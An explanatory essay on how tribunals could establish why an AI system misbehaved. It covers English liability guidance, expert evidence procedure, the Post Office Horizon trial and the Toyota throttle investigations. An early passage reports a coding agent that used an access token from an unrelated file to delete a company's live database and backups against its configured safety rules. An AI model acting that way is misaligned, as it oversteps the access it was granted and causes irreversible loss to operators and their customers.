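# How tribunals could establish why an AI system misbehaved

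## What a tribunal must find, and how it hears experts

An AI system can cause loss when, for example, a chatbot gives a customer wrong information, a diagnostic tool misreads a scan, or a coding assistant deletes a company's files. If the people who suffered the loss and the companies behind the system cannot agree on who should pay, the dispute may go to a tribunal, which is either a court or a panel of arbitrators whose authority the parties have accepted. The tribunal must then work out what went wrong inside a product that even its makers may not fully understand, and it usually needs experts to do so.

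Very few such cases have reached the courts, as Whittaker (2026) notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* In England the main guidance comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. Its July 2026 statement on AI harms, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, concluded that ordinary contract and negligence law can deal with them. The law firm Mills & Reeve (2026), in *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms*, reports that the Taskforce expects causation to be among the most heavily litigated issues. If so, much of the difficulty will lie in establishing the facts.

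### The factual questions

An incident from April 2026 illustrates those facts. PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software, was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent hit a credential problem while working in a test copy of the software. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The command erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Railway later restored the data, and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said he had contacted lawyers.

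A tribunal would start by establishing which inputs the system received, which commands it sent, and when. Published accounts differ even on this point. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS ran the agent against live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. A tribunal could settle that from logs, the stored records of what a system received, produced and did, but not from the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked the agent what had happened, it wrote that it had guessed and had broken every principle it had been given. Press coverage called this a confession, but the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, warns that a model's account of how it reached an output is not necessarily reliable, because the same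 statistical process generates both the output and the account.

The tribunal must separately consider whether the behaviour departed from the specification, which is the document or test that sets out how a system is meant to behave. There may be several specifications, such as a contract, the developer's published documentation and the customer's own instructions. Crane says his project's configuration contained explicit safety rules. An engineer can say whether the agent broke them, but it is a question of law whether anyone had promised that the agent would obey them, and possibly no one had.

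A tribunal must also find what caused the misbehaviour and whether the harm would have happened anyway. English lawyers handle both questions with the "but for" test, which is whether the loss would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. It still helps to keep the questions apart. Suppose a chatbot misstates a refund policy because of an error in its instructions, but the customer had already bought the ticket. The cause of the wrong answer is clear, but the answer cost the customer nothing. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, the data would probably have survived without the stray token, or with a confirmation step at Railway, and a different model might also have stopped to ask. The test can therefore identify several causes at once, and it does not settle who should bear the loss.

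That choice is a legal one. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and the tribunal has to connect the failure to the conduct of a person or company. It decides whether that person or company owed the claimant a duty and broke it, whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, and whether a later event broke the chain of causation. These questions need different amounts of technical explanation. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody knows whether it misidentified the child as rubbish or calculated that the home would stay cleaner with the child out of the way. The answer may not matter for foreseeability, because negligence law does not require the exact mechanism to have been foreseeable, but it matters much more for deciding whether the manufacturer was careless.

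### Where the cause can lie

A deployed AI system is a model with a lot of other software and data around it. The company that offers the system to users, called the operator, often did not train the model.

| Part | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds | The model's developer |
| Training data | The material from which the model learned | The developer, or a firm that trained the model further for a special task |
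| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message | The operator |
| Retrieved documents | Files or web pages that the system fetches and adds to the model's input | The operator, or an outside publisher |
| Tools | Other software that the model can call, such as a search engine or a database | The operator and the tool's supplier |
| Settings | Choices such as model version, permissions and how long the model reasons | The operator |
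| User's input | The messages, files and access that a user supplies | The user |

An AI system's behaviour can get worse without any change to its weights. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, complained for about two months that its work had deteriorated. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. One altered the default setting for how much the model reasons. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, which made the model forgetful. The third added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. The faults were in the software surrounding the models, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models themselves were not to blame.

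Anthropic had trouble finding the changes behind Claude's decline. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline, and the company's own tests did not reproduce it at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from the public, the bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the tests were too narrow to catch a 3 per cent drop in quality. An outside expert who opened a fresh session and tried a few tasks would also have missed the bug. Stella Laurenzo did better by working from records. Her independent audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. The symptoms she reported closely matched Anthropic's findings, though Anthropic's account did not confirm all her claims. Anthropic supplied the dated list of changes that explained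 the symptoms.

Each party has a reason to blame a part that somebody else controls. Developers tend to blame the user. In *Raine v OpenAI*, a family sued in California after the suicide of their son Adam, who had been confiding in ChatGPT. According to TechSpot, OpenAI pleaded in November 2025 that his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product had caused or contributed to the harm. The family's lawyer replied in a statement that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). The dispute is partly about the specification, because OpenAI relies on its terms of service while the family relies on how the product behaved.

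Operators sit between developers and users and can blame either. Crane, who was a customer of Cursor and an operator towards his own clients, said that he had bought the best model on sale and written safety rules for it, and he blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems before making them safe. The case against him is that he let the agent run where it could reach production data. A user will say that the developer and the operator both sold something that did not work.

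A good deal of money depends on which description the tribunal accepts. On the Taskforce's reading of English law, as Whittaker summarises it, a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is mostly not liable where the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. Freshfields (2026), in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, adds that the Taskforce distinguishes misuse from autonomous action. A knife manufacturer is not generally liable for a stabbing, and an AI developer will often be able to make the same argument about a malicious user. If the system acted by itself, the developer or operator is "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Even a defendant who is liable can benefit from showing that the claimant was also careless,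 since a court can then reduce the damages.

### Proving it

The claimant normally carries the burden of proof. The standard in civil cases is the balance of probabilities, so a fact is proved if it is more likely true than not. When a loss has several possible causes, the outcome can depend on who is responsible for each. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a faulty tool caused the loss at 40 per cent, the model's weights at 35 per cent and a bad setting at 25 per cent. If a different company is responsible for each, the claimant has not proved a case against any of them. If one company is responsible for all three, and each fault would have breached its duty, the claimant wins without having to prove which one caused the loss.

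English law has some ways around the problem. In *Fairchild*, science could not show which of several asbestos exposures had caused a cancer, so the House of Lords accepted proof that a defendant had materially increased the risk. Another rule covers several wrongdoers who each contribute to a single harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a claimant may then need to show only that a defendant "materially contributed to the damage". The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why either rule could not apply to AI, but its opinion is not a court ruling.

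The two English bodies differ on how hard it will be to prove causation in practice. The Law Commission thinks it can be "exceedingly difficult" to find out why a system produced an output, if it is possible at all. It adds that a victim will probably need expensive experts, and that trade secrecy may keep the relevant data from those experts. The Taskforce says the difficulty is no worse than in other fields, and that experts can experiment by changing the prompts and observing the outputs.

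I think both can be right, because they are partly answering different questions.

The "but for" test asks whether the output would have been different if some input, setting or instruction had changed, and an expert can test that without knowing how the weights produce an answer. The expert must repeat the experiment enough times to allow for variation in the model's answers, and needs the same model version, the recorded inputs and the same session state, which systems do not always keep. Commenting on the Taskforce's earlier draft, the law firm Bristows mentions systems that fail to log key inputs, and expects courts to fall back on the practical approaches they use in other technical cases.

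### Court or arbitration

A court has authority over a defendant even without the defendant's consent, usually sits in public, and can order outsiders to produce evidence. Its decisions can be appealed. Arbitration requires consent, generally given through a clause in a contract, so it binds only those who agreed to it. If PocketOS had such a clause with one supplier, the other suppliers could refuse to take part.

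Arbitration is also more private, which suits a developer with secrets to protect but means that other customers may never learn why a model failed. Courts will usually set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as a lack of jurisdiction or serious procedural unfairness. If the arbitrators misunderstand how a model works, a court normally won't correct the mistake, so the way they hear experts matters more.

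Many arbitrators take their procedure from the International Bar Association's *Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2021). The association adopted this version in December 2020 and lists no later one among its guidelines. The rules apply if the parties agree on them or the arbitrators decide to use them, and either group can vary them.

### Ways of hearing experts

Each side usually brings its own expert. Under Article 5 of the rules, a party-appointed expert submits a written report that sets out the expert's instructions, methods and evidence, discloses any past or present relationship with the parties, and states that the expert is independent of them. The other side can then cross-examine the expert at the hearing. If it asks to do so and the expert fails to appear without a valid reason, the arbitrators must normally disregard the report.

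A party-appointed expert may favour the party that pays them. Charles Russell Speechlys' *The Use of Experts in International Arbitration* calls the neutrality of such experts "to an extent, a fiction", and the arbitrator Doug Jones (2023), in *Party Appointed Experts in International Arbitration*, lists partiality and expense among the problems.

One way to narrow the gap between opposing experts is Article 5.4, which lets the arbitrators order them to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they still dispute, and why. The arbitrators can do this before the experts write their reports, which seems the most useful time in an AI case because the experts could agree on which model version to test, on which inputs and how many times, before either has a result to defend.

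The other procedure is concurrent evidence, in which opposing experts answer questions together on the same points. The IBA rules call it witness conferencing, and lawyers often call it hot-tubbing. The tribunal doesn't have to compare answers given days or weeks apart. But the procedure can favour whoever speaks most forcefully, so Charles Russell Speechlys recommend strict ground rules.

The parties can instead share a single joint expert. This is cheaper but rare, because they have to agree on whom to appoint, and the side that dislikes the report will usually want its own expert, which removes the saving. The IBA rules have no article on single joint experts, but they do not stop the parties from agreeing to one.

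A tribunal-appointed expert answers to the arbitrators. Courts in the civil-law tradition, which covers most of continental Europe, have long appointed experts themselves, while common-law systems such as England's leave experts mainly to the parties. Article 6 combines the two approaches. The arbitrators consult the parties, set the expert's terms of reference and hear objections to the expert's independence. The expert can ask a party for information or for access to its systems, and must record any refusal and its effect on the findings. The parties may question the expert and file reports from their own experts in reply, and the arbitrators may reject the expert's conclusions. Such appointments are uncommon, and when the parties respond with their own experts, the tribunal's expert adds to the cost.

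Finally, the parties can choose a decision-maker who understands the technology, either as an arbitrator or through expert determination, in which a specialist decides the technical dispute outright. But few people know every field a case involves. The process is also less open, because nobody cross-examines an arbitrator on what they already believe about language models.

### Getting at the system

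An expert can do little if the other side withholds access to the system. Access can range from trying out inputs to examining the weights, and the IBA rules are broad enough to cover all of it. Their definition of a document includes a "program or data of any kind", which on its plain meaning covers logs, system prompts and weights. Article 7 lets the arbitrators inspect "systems" and "processes", or have an expert appointed by the tribunal or a party do so, and gives the parties a right to attend.

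A party requesting documents has to make a narrow and specific request, and explain why the material is relevant and would affect the outcome. File format also needs early attention. The IBA's commentary on the rules (2021) says parties will generally not hand over electronic files in their native format with full metadata, because doing so is expensive. For logs, that metadata may include the times and version numbers that the experts most need.

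A developer can object to producing a document on grounds of technical confidentiality, if the arbitrators find those grounds compelling. The arbitrators can also order production under protective terms. In exceptional cases, Article 3.8 lets them send a disputed document to an independent expert, who reports only on whether the objection is sound. According to the commentary, arbitrators should generally not read the document themselves, because they cannot forget it if they uphold the objection. Appointing a neutral expert on the main dispute does not by itself keep secrets from the opponent, because Article 6 entitles the parties to whatever information that expert receives.

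If a party withholds evidence that the arbitrators have ordered it to produce, and has no satisfactory explanation, the arbitrators may infer that the evidence would have hurt its case. The threat of that inference works only against parties to the arbitration. When an operator has built its product on another company's model, the developer holds the model's weights and may never have signed the arbitration agreement. Article 3.9 of the IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence then allows the arbitrators to take whatever steps the law makes available to obtain the evidence, which in some countries include a subpoena.

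## The Post Office Horizon trial: two opposed experts and a faulty accounting system

English courts have held a long trial about a faulty accounting system, though not yet one about a faulty AI system. In *Bates v Post Office*, nearly 600 people, most of whom had run local branches, argued that the Post Office had blamed them for shortfalls created by its Horizon software. Each side called one IT expert. Mr Justice Fraser preferred the claimants' expert in all the major respects and explained why in detail in his judgment of December 2019.

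Horizon records sales at the counter and keeps each branch's accounts. The Post Office introduced it from late 1999 and moved to an online version in 2010, and Fujitsu ran both. By the time of the trial, it handled about six million transactions a day. Fraser (2019) explains in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* that every four or five weeks, the sub-postmaster who ran a branch compared the cash and stock on the premises with the amounts in Horizon's accounts. The sub-postmaster had to pay any shortfall or ask for time to pay.

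The Post Office blamed the shortfalls on carelessness, mistakes or crime. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence.

### Fifteen agreed questions

The claimants had different contracts, branches and losses. The court first decided what the contracts meant, then held a separate trial in 2019 on how Horizon worked, instead of trying every claim in full. It ordered the leading barristers on both sides to agree a list of technical questions in advance.

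The parties agreed on 15 issues, along with a definition of "the Horizon System" that covered the hardware, software and communications equipment in branches and data centres. Issue 1 was how far it was possible or likely that bugs could cause shortfalls or make Horizon's records unreliable. Issue 3 was how far the system was "robust" and extremely unlikely to cause shortfalls. Other issues covered Horizon's internal checks, whether Fujitsu could alter branch data remotely, and what information a sub-postmaster could see. The question of whether a bug had caused any particular claimant's loss was left for later.

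The parties still disagreed about what the questions meant. At trial the Post Office treated Issue 1 as asking whether bugs had actually caused the claimants' shortfalls. Fraser held that this reading ignored the word "potential". The Post Office had a reason to want more than a bare yes. Its barrister suggested to the claimants' expert that answering "yes, it is possible" would not help the court much, and the expert agreed. But the Post Office had approved the wording a year earlier, and its own expert spent much of his effort on a question that the court had not asked.

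### What the experts agreed

The claimants' expert was Jason Coyne, who had 30 years' experience in IT, including work on point-of-sale and accounting systems. The Post Office called Robert Worden, a physicist by training who had designed database software and given evidence in several large IT cases. Coyne started from Fujitsu's records of individual faults and drew conclusions from them. Worden, who called his method "top down", studied Horizon's architecture and asked how well its safeguards contained errors.

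The two experts signed four joint statements between September 2018 and March 2019, organized by issue and totalling about 100 pages. In the first, they recorded that bugs had caused actual discrepancies in branch accounts, so from then on they mostly argued about how many and how large. In the third, they agreed that the Post Office depended on Fujitsu to tell it whether a bug had caused a shortfall, and that many bugs can have the same effects as a user's mistake.

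Worden had wanted the experts to decide first what was "worth agreeing", so they would not list details one of them thought unimportant. The judge rejected this. If two experts agree on a technical detail, they should record it and let the court decide whether it matters.

The second joint statement contained a table of 29 entries that became known as the bug table. The Post Office had acknowledged two bugs before the litigation. By the end of the trial, Worden accepted 11 of the entries as bugs. The Post Office's lawyers went further than their own expert and disputed only eight entries outright.

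| Post Office's position at the end of the trial | Entries |
|---|---|
| Not a bug | 8 |
| A bug, but with no effect on branch accounts | 3 |
| A bug with only a "transient" effect on branch accounts | 9 |
| A bug with an actual or potential lasting effect, since resolved | 9 |

Some of the denials were hard to sustain. The Post Office said that entry 23, about foreign currency, was not a bug, although Fujitsu had written in its own record of the problem that there was "a bug in the code". The Post Office did accept entry 10, which had produced discrepancies of about £43,000 at one branch and £52,800 at another.

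The table was unclear. The experts had agreed that they had seen strong evidence of "between 12 and 29" bugs that caused lasting discrepancies, and both legal teams took 29 to be Coyne's figure. In cross-examination he first said it should be 13, and after lunch he corrected this to 21, because some of the entries concerned a different issue. The judge accepted his explanation, but a column showing each expert's answer to each issue would have prevented this confusion.

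Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, based his account of the system mainly on the two experts' reports, and reproduced Worden's explanation of double-entry bookkeeping because he found it very helpful. On the evidence analysed there, he concluded that the original Horizon was not robust. He found the 2010 online version better, but thought its robustness was questionable and did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it. Both experts thought the version in use since 2017 was relatively robust.

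### One bug, from 2010 to the judgment

The Dalmellington bug is named after the branch where it was discovered. It appears to have affected only sub-postmasters who ran an outreach branch, a small additional service in another place. When they recorded a delivery of cash, Horizon could count the same pouch more than once, so the accounts showed money that the branch did not have.

The bug had probably been in the system since 2010, but Fujitsu discovered it only in 2015. Fujitsu's investigation found more than 110 occurrences at 88 branches, and one branch's accounts were out by about £25,000. In nearly every case, Post Office staff had already found the discrepancy and issued a transaction correction, which adjusts the branch's accounts, but nobody had found the cause.

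In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, read a blog post about the error and asked for a report that addressed its points in order. A senior colleague, Rob Houghton, called for an urgent review, but later the same day he told the staff involved to stand down. The Post Office blacked out much of the email chain before disclosing it, and none of its witnesses explained why he had changed his mind.

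In the February 2019 bug table, Worden did not acknowledge Dalmellington as a bug. He wrote that the Post Office's checks caught errors in cash deliveries whatever their cause. Days later, he and Coyne jointly cited Dalmellington as a software fault that looks like a user error. At trial, the Post Office's barrister still suggested to Coyne that the cause was human error, and Coyne replied that the system had "made it look like a human error". In its closing submissions, the Post Office accepted that Dalmellington was a bug but said its effect was transient. Fraser found that it was plainly a bug, and that a branch's accounts were wrong until somebody corrected them.

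### Why the judge preferred Coyne

Worden made the argument about transient effects. He counted a bug as affecting a branch's accounts only if the loss was never corrected, which excluded even losses that took months to correct. The agreed issues did not distinguish between lasting and transient effects. Worden also ignored the fact that a sub-postmaster's shortfall fell due at the end of the trading period, whether or not a correction would arrive later.

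In *Expert Report of Dr Robert Worden*, Worden (2018) based his case for Horizon on 18 "countermeasures", such as secure storage, double-entry accounting and testing. He argued that very few errors had got past them all to cause significant inaccuracies. He thought Horizon very robust compared with other major systems he had worked on, and complained that Coyne had not assessed the countermeasures at all.

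The judge accepted that some of the countermeasures on Worden's list were real safeguards, such as a database that cannot be left half-updated after a power cut. But the list also included people noticing and correcting errors. Worden described sub-postmasters' checks on their own accounts as a key part of one countermeasure, even though sub-postmasters were the victims of any fault they missed. The claimants' barrister suggested, and the judge agreed, that by this logic the lawsuit itself would count as a Horizon countermeasure. The definition of the system that the parties had agreed at the start helped here, because it covered equipment and software but not the Post Office's staff or its sub-postmasters.

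Worden also tried to calculate how likely it was that a bug had caused a claimant's shortfall. The Post Office had an average of 13,560 branches over 19 years, which makes about 3.1 million monthly branch accounts (13,560 × 12 × 19). The claimants' branches handled only 0.37 times as many transactions as the average branch, so he reduced their exposure by that factor, which is equivalent to spreading each bug over about 8 million accounts. If a bug occurred 16 times and cost £1,000 each time, the chance that it affected a particular claimant's branch in a particular month would be 16 in 8 million, or two in a million. Horizon would have needed 50,000 such bugs for the chance to reach one in ten, and the experts had found only a handful.

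Fraser called this method "wholly flawed". It assumed that bugs occur at random, but the Dalmellington bug affected outreach branches, and another affected only foreign exchange. It also treated the claimants as a random sample of sub-postmasters, when they had joined the case because they had unexplained shortfalls.

Worden's calculation is mistaken because it starts from a month chosen at random, while the dispute is about months in which money is missing. Suppose that in every million monthly accounts, two show a £1,000 shortfall because of a bug and two because of theft. Both causes are rare, but the bug explains half of the shortfalls. Someone investigating a rare failure of an AI system could easily make the same error by quoting its overall failure rate.

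Worden answered that he had tilted his estimates in the claimants' favour, and that the court could put different assumptions into his spreadsheets and run them again. He calculated that bugs could account for at most 0.4 per cent of the claimed losses. The judge thought that no recalculation could fix a method built on those assumptions. The judge's own handling of the mathematics was imperfect when he discussed at length whether Worden should have added or multiplied the chances of two separate bugs. Worden wanted the chance that at least one of two rare bugs would occur, and adding gives a very close approximation to that. The judge said that this point was not part of his reasons.

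The most serious criticism concerned remote access. Richard Roll, who had worked for Fujitsu in Horizon's early years, said in a witness statement that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses said this was impossible, and Worden wrote in his first report that he had "established" that Roll was wrong. Fujitsu's witnesses then corrected their statements and accepted that it could be done. In his second report, Worden still kept to his opinion and said he needed more facts, such as who had done it and how often.

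In the witness box he conceded that "established" had been the wrong word. He defended the second report, saying he had been reticent because he had not seen enough evidence. The judge called his approach a "particularly egregious failure" of impartiality. When witnesses disagree about the facts, an expert should say what follows if each version is true and leave the court to choose between them.

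Worden had also obtained information from Gareth Jenkins of Fujitsu, who knew Horizon very well but gave no witness statement. Worden did not list Jenkins as a source, kept no summary of their exchanges to give the other side, and often did not show where he had relied on him. Coyne therefore did not have the same information, and the claimants could not cross-examine Jenkins. The same problem could arise if an AI developer's engineers briefed an expert on its model.

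The judge concluded that Worden's evidence was not entirely independent of the Post Office's and Fujitsu's interests. The judge did not know whether the talks with Jenkins had influenced Worden subconsciously, though experiments suggest that experts can come to favour the side that hires them. He also credited Worden with finding some bugs that the Post Office and Fujitsu had not known about or admitted.

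Coyne faced accusations of bias too. The Post Office said that he had only looked for bugs, with no sense of scale. It also pointed out that a Scottish judge had criticised his evidence in another case, *CGI v Agilisys*, as unbalanced and selective only months before the trial. Fraser read the Scottish judgment carefully and found that Coyne had not repeated those faults. Checking how an expert did the work in the current case seems more reliable than relying on his record in earlier ones.

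### What the records allowed the experts to see

Coyne's method depended on two kinds of Fujitsu record. A known error log, or KEL, described a known problem and how support staff should deal with it. A PEAK recorded the investigation of a particular incident. The KELs were shorter, but they could make a recurring fault look like a single event, and Fujitsu did not create one for every known error. An expert had to read the PEAKs to learn how often a bug had occurred and how it had affected the accounts.

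In its written defence the Post Office said that it did not control the error log and that, as far as it knew, nothing in the log could affect the accuracy of a branch's accounts. The records showed otherwise. In one from 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that the Callendar Square bug had "been around for years" and affected a number of sites most weeks. The official classifications were less reliable than the notes, because Fujitsu's staff sometimes ruled out user error during an investigation and then closed the PEAK with a misleading code.

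Although both experts had the same access, Coyne and his assistants went through about 7,500 PEAKs and KELs, roughly ten times as many as Worden. Worden had had the full set of PEAKs since 2018, but he thought the KELs were usually enough. He also did not support Coyne's requests for more information, because he felt he already had plenty to read.

Some records came too late. In July 2018 Coyne asked for documents recording changes that Fujitsu had made to the live system, but the Post Office's solicitors said they were irrelevant. During the trial Worden used documents of the same kind for a third report. He sent it directly to the judge and said the Post Office's lawyers had advised him to do so, but the Post Office never applied to rely on it. In autumn 2019, months after the hearing had ended, Fujitsu produced about 5,000 more KELs. Neither expert had been able to use them in evidence,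 and the judge took no account of them.

Fujitsu had never created some other records. The experts agreed that it should have logged everything its most privileged users did, but between 2009 and 2015 it logged only when these users signed in and out, not what they changed. An AI company would leave the same gap if it recorded that an engineer had opened a system prompt but not what the engineer had edited.

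The audit data, a protected record of every transaction and keystroke, was the best evidence of what had happened in a branch. The Post Office usually relied instead on summaries drawn from its management systems. In October 2012 a summary listed the sub-postmaster at Lepton as having reversed a £76.09 phone bill payment. He denied it but paid the Post Office, and brought in a forensic accountant. Jenkins checked the audit data and found that the sub-postmaster had not reversed the payment. Fujitsu charged for requests above an annual allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that the charge discouraged staff from requesting the data. The judge accepted that the Post Office could not consult the audit data for every correction, but he saw no excuse for failing to do so in a serious dispute, let alone a prosecution.

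### The presumption that the computer was right

Sub-postmasters who faced prosecution had a further difficulty because criminal courts presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. The Society for Computers and Law's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces this rule, which still applies, to an Act of 1999. Before the change, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to prove that the computer had been working properly. Computer Weekly reports that the Law Commission recommended the change.

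A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault. For a sub-postmaster, much of that evidence was in Fujitsu's error logs and incident records. The two experts agreed in 2018 that the causes of some discrepancies could be difficult or impossible to identify from the reports that sub-postmasters could see. A defendant who was right about Horizon might therefore have had no evidence to challenge it.

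Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024. A public inquiry is also examining the scandal. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the first volume of the inquiry's final report highlights how the misuse of computer evidence affected people.

Reform of the presumption has been slower. The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on it between January and April 2025. BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, replied that the presumption was increasingly unfit for use. The former lawyer Stephen Mason wanted a code of practice for judges and lawyers that experts would keep up to date. Computer Weekly also reports that Fraser sees no simple replacement. The government that issued the call left office in 2026. In September 2026 the official page was still labelled "Closed call for evidence", so the presumption appears to remain in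 place.

According to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the Ministry wants any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. It is unclear which category Horizon would fall into, because its accounts looked like a plain record of what had happened at the counter, but bugs had added erroneous entries. An AI agent's logs would be hard to classify for the same reason. The call is also confined to criminal proceedings, so it would not by itself change how civil courts treat such logs.

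### Whether the result vindicates opposing experts

*Bates* offers some evidence, though not proof, that the adversarial system works. Coyne, whose client had strong reason to want the bugs found, read thousands of records to find them. Cross-examination then exposed Worden's assumptions and his undisclosed conversations with Jenkins. During the litigation, the number of bugs the Post Office admitted rose from two to 21.

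But the judgment came almost 20 years after Horizon's earliest days, when Bates complained that he could not get the information he needed to explain his shortfalls. By mid-2019 the two sides had reported costs of more than £25 million for the whole litigation, compared with about £18 million claimed for the shortfalls. Hardly any sub-postmaster could have paid for such a case alone. The sub-postmaster at Lepton hired an accountant over £76.09 because he feared for his reputation, and without his persistence the error would probably never have come to light.

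Evidence from outside the expert reports also helped the claimants win. Roll's evidence led to Fujitsu's admission about remote access. Fraser thought the cross-examination of Horizon's chief architect, a Post Office witness, was enough on its own to support Coyne's conclusions. Much of what Coyne reported was already in Fujitsu's files, written by its own staff. An early order to produce the PEAKs and the audit data might have brought out much of this evidence sooner and more cheaply, whoever appointed the experts.

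A single court-appointed expert might not have done better. Worden was highly qualified, and an expert with no client might have chosen the same top-down method in good faith. If that expert had reported that Horizon was robust, the sub-postmasters would have needed somebody like Coyne to read the PEAKs and show why the report was wrong.

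## The Toyota acceleration cases: two investigations of the same software

In the Horizon litigation, the experts could read thousands of notes that Fujitsu's staff had made about particular faults. The experts who examined the 2005 Toyota Camry had no equivalent, because the car's engine software did not record its own failures. When drivers said that their cars had sped up by themselves, investigators had to read the code to work out whether it could have caused this. A NASA team and a team hired by people suing Toyota both examined the code for the same model and reached different conclusions.

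The throttle is a valve that controls how much air an engine gets, and therefore how much power it produces. In the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the Camry's mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, software and a small motor. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2011) reports that Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in 2009 and 2010 because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Neither recall covered the 2005 Camry, and some engineers suspected the electronics.

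### NASA's ten months

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, asked NASA whether weaknesses in the electronic throttle could cause unintended acceleration, and whether they could realistically do so in everyday driving. It did not ask NASA to decide what had caused any particular crash. According to NASA's report, *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), NASA approved the work in March 2010 and finished the report in January 2011. The report lists 33 specialists, who had six cars whose owners had complained and what NASA called unrestricted access to the design and source code.

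The complaints alone were inconclusive. From 2000 to 2010 the regulator received 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration across all makes. NASA found no consistent rise in reports when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle, though they did rise with publicity. But more than half of the events the team reviewed involved unexplained large throttle openings.

The team searched more than 280,000 lines of code with automated tools, built models of the throttle functions and tested them against real hardware. It exposed the six cars to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels, which made some engines slow or stall but none speed up. It found that a tin whisker, a hair-like metal crystal, had caused a short circuit in one faulty pedal. The short could make a car respond jerkily, but releasing the pedal still closed the throttle.

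NASA described two hypothetical ways the electronics could open the throttle wide without leaving a fault code. One required two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors. The other required a software malfunction in the main processor that would open the throttle, keep fuel and ignition working, and go undetected by the safeguards. The team looked for a path through the code that could cause such a malfunction and found none.

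NASA found no proof that the electronics caused the large throttle openings, and its tests did not point to them as a likely cause. It added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur", because no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complex software was free of errors. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood made a much stronger claim. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as announcing, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

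### Barr's eighteen months

Michael Barr is an engineer who specialises in embedded software, the kind built into devices such as pacemakers and cars. Lawyers for people suing Toyota hired him in 2011. Barr (2013), in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, writes that from January 2012 he led a team of seven engineers who read Toyota's code in a secure room in Maryland, where guards let no paper in or out. They had access to the code for about 18 months, and Barr's report of April 2013 ran to more than 800 pages.

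Barr's team built on NASA's work and examined parts of the system that NASA had not, including the software in a second chip that monitored the main processor. A Toyota engineer testified that Toyota never received that code from its supplier. The team also studied the operating system, ran parts of the software in a simulator and tested its theories in real Camrys.

It could also check what Toyota had told NASA. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides Barr showed the jury, lists several errors in NASA's information. NASA believed that the main processor's memory had hardware to detect and correct corrupted data, but the 2005 Camry had none. Toyota had told NASA that the program used at most 41 per cent of its stack, a working area of memory. Barr calculated 94 per cent, before counting some functions that called themselves, which used still more. If the stack overflowed, it could overwrite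 the operating system's data. NASA also thought that the software kept spare copies of the important throttle data, but Barr found crucial items with no copy.

NASA was the more independent investigator, since it worked for the regulator and had no stake in the lawsuits, but it still received wrong information. The plaintiffs' lawyers could question Toyota's engineers under oath, and their expert could compare the answers with the code. A neutral expert on an AI system would need similar powers, and access to suppliers as well as to the company that sold the product.

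### How the death of a task could hold the throttle open

The Camry's main processor ran 24 tasks. A task is a small program that does one job, such as timing a spark or measuring wheel speed. The operating system switches rapidly between tasks and keeps one bit, a 0 or a 1, for each task to record whether it is active. If an error changes a task's bit, the operating system stops running that task, which engineers call task death. Radiation can flip a bit in a chip, and so can a bug that writes data to the wrong place in memory.

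Barr's theory concerned one task, which the court papers called Task X to keep its real name secret. Every eight milliseconds, Task X calculated how far to open the throttle, mainly from the position of the accelerator pedal, and stored the result as a number. A separate motor-control task read the number and moved the throttle.

If Task X stops running while the throttle is open, the motor-control task keeps reading the last number that Task X stored and holds the throttle at that angle. Lifting off the accelerator has no effect, because no task is reading the pedal. Another of the plaintiffs' experts tested this in a car with its cruise control set to 68 mph. After Task X stopped, the car accelerated past 90 mph, and no safeguard intervened for 30 seconds. Memory corruption could also change the stored number directly, with the same effect as pressing the accelerator.

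Toyota had several layers of protection, but Barr argued that each had a gap.

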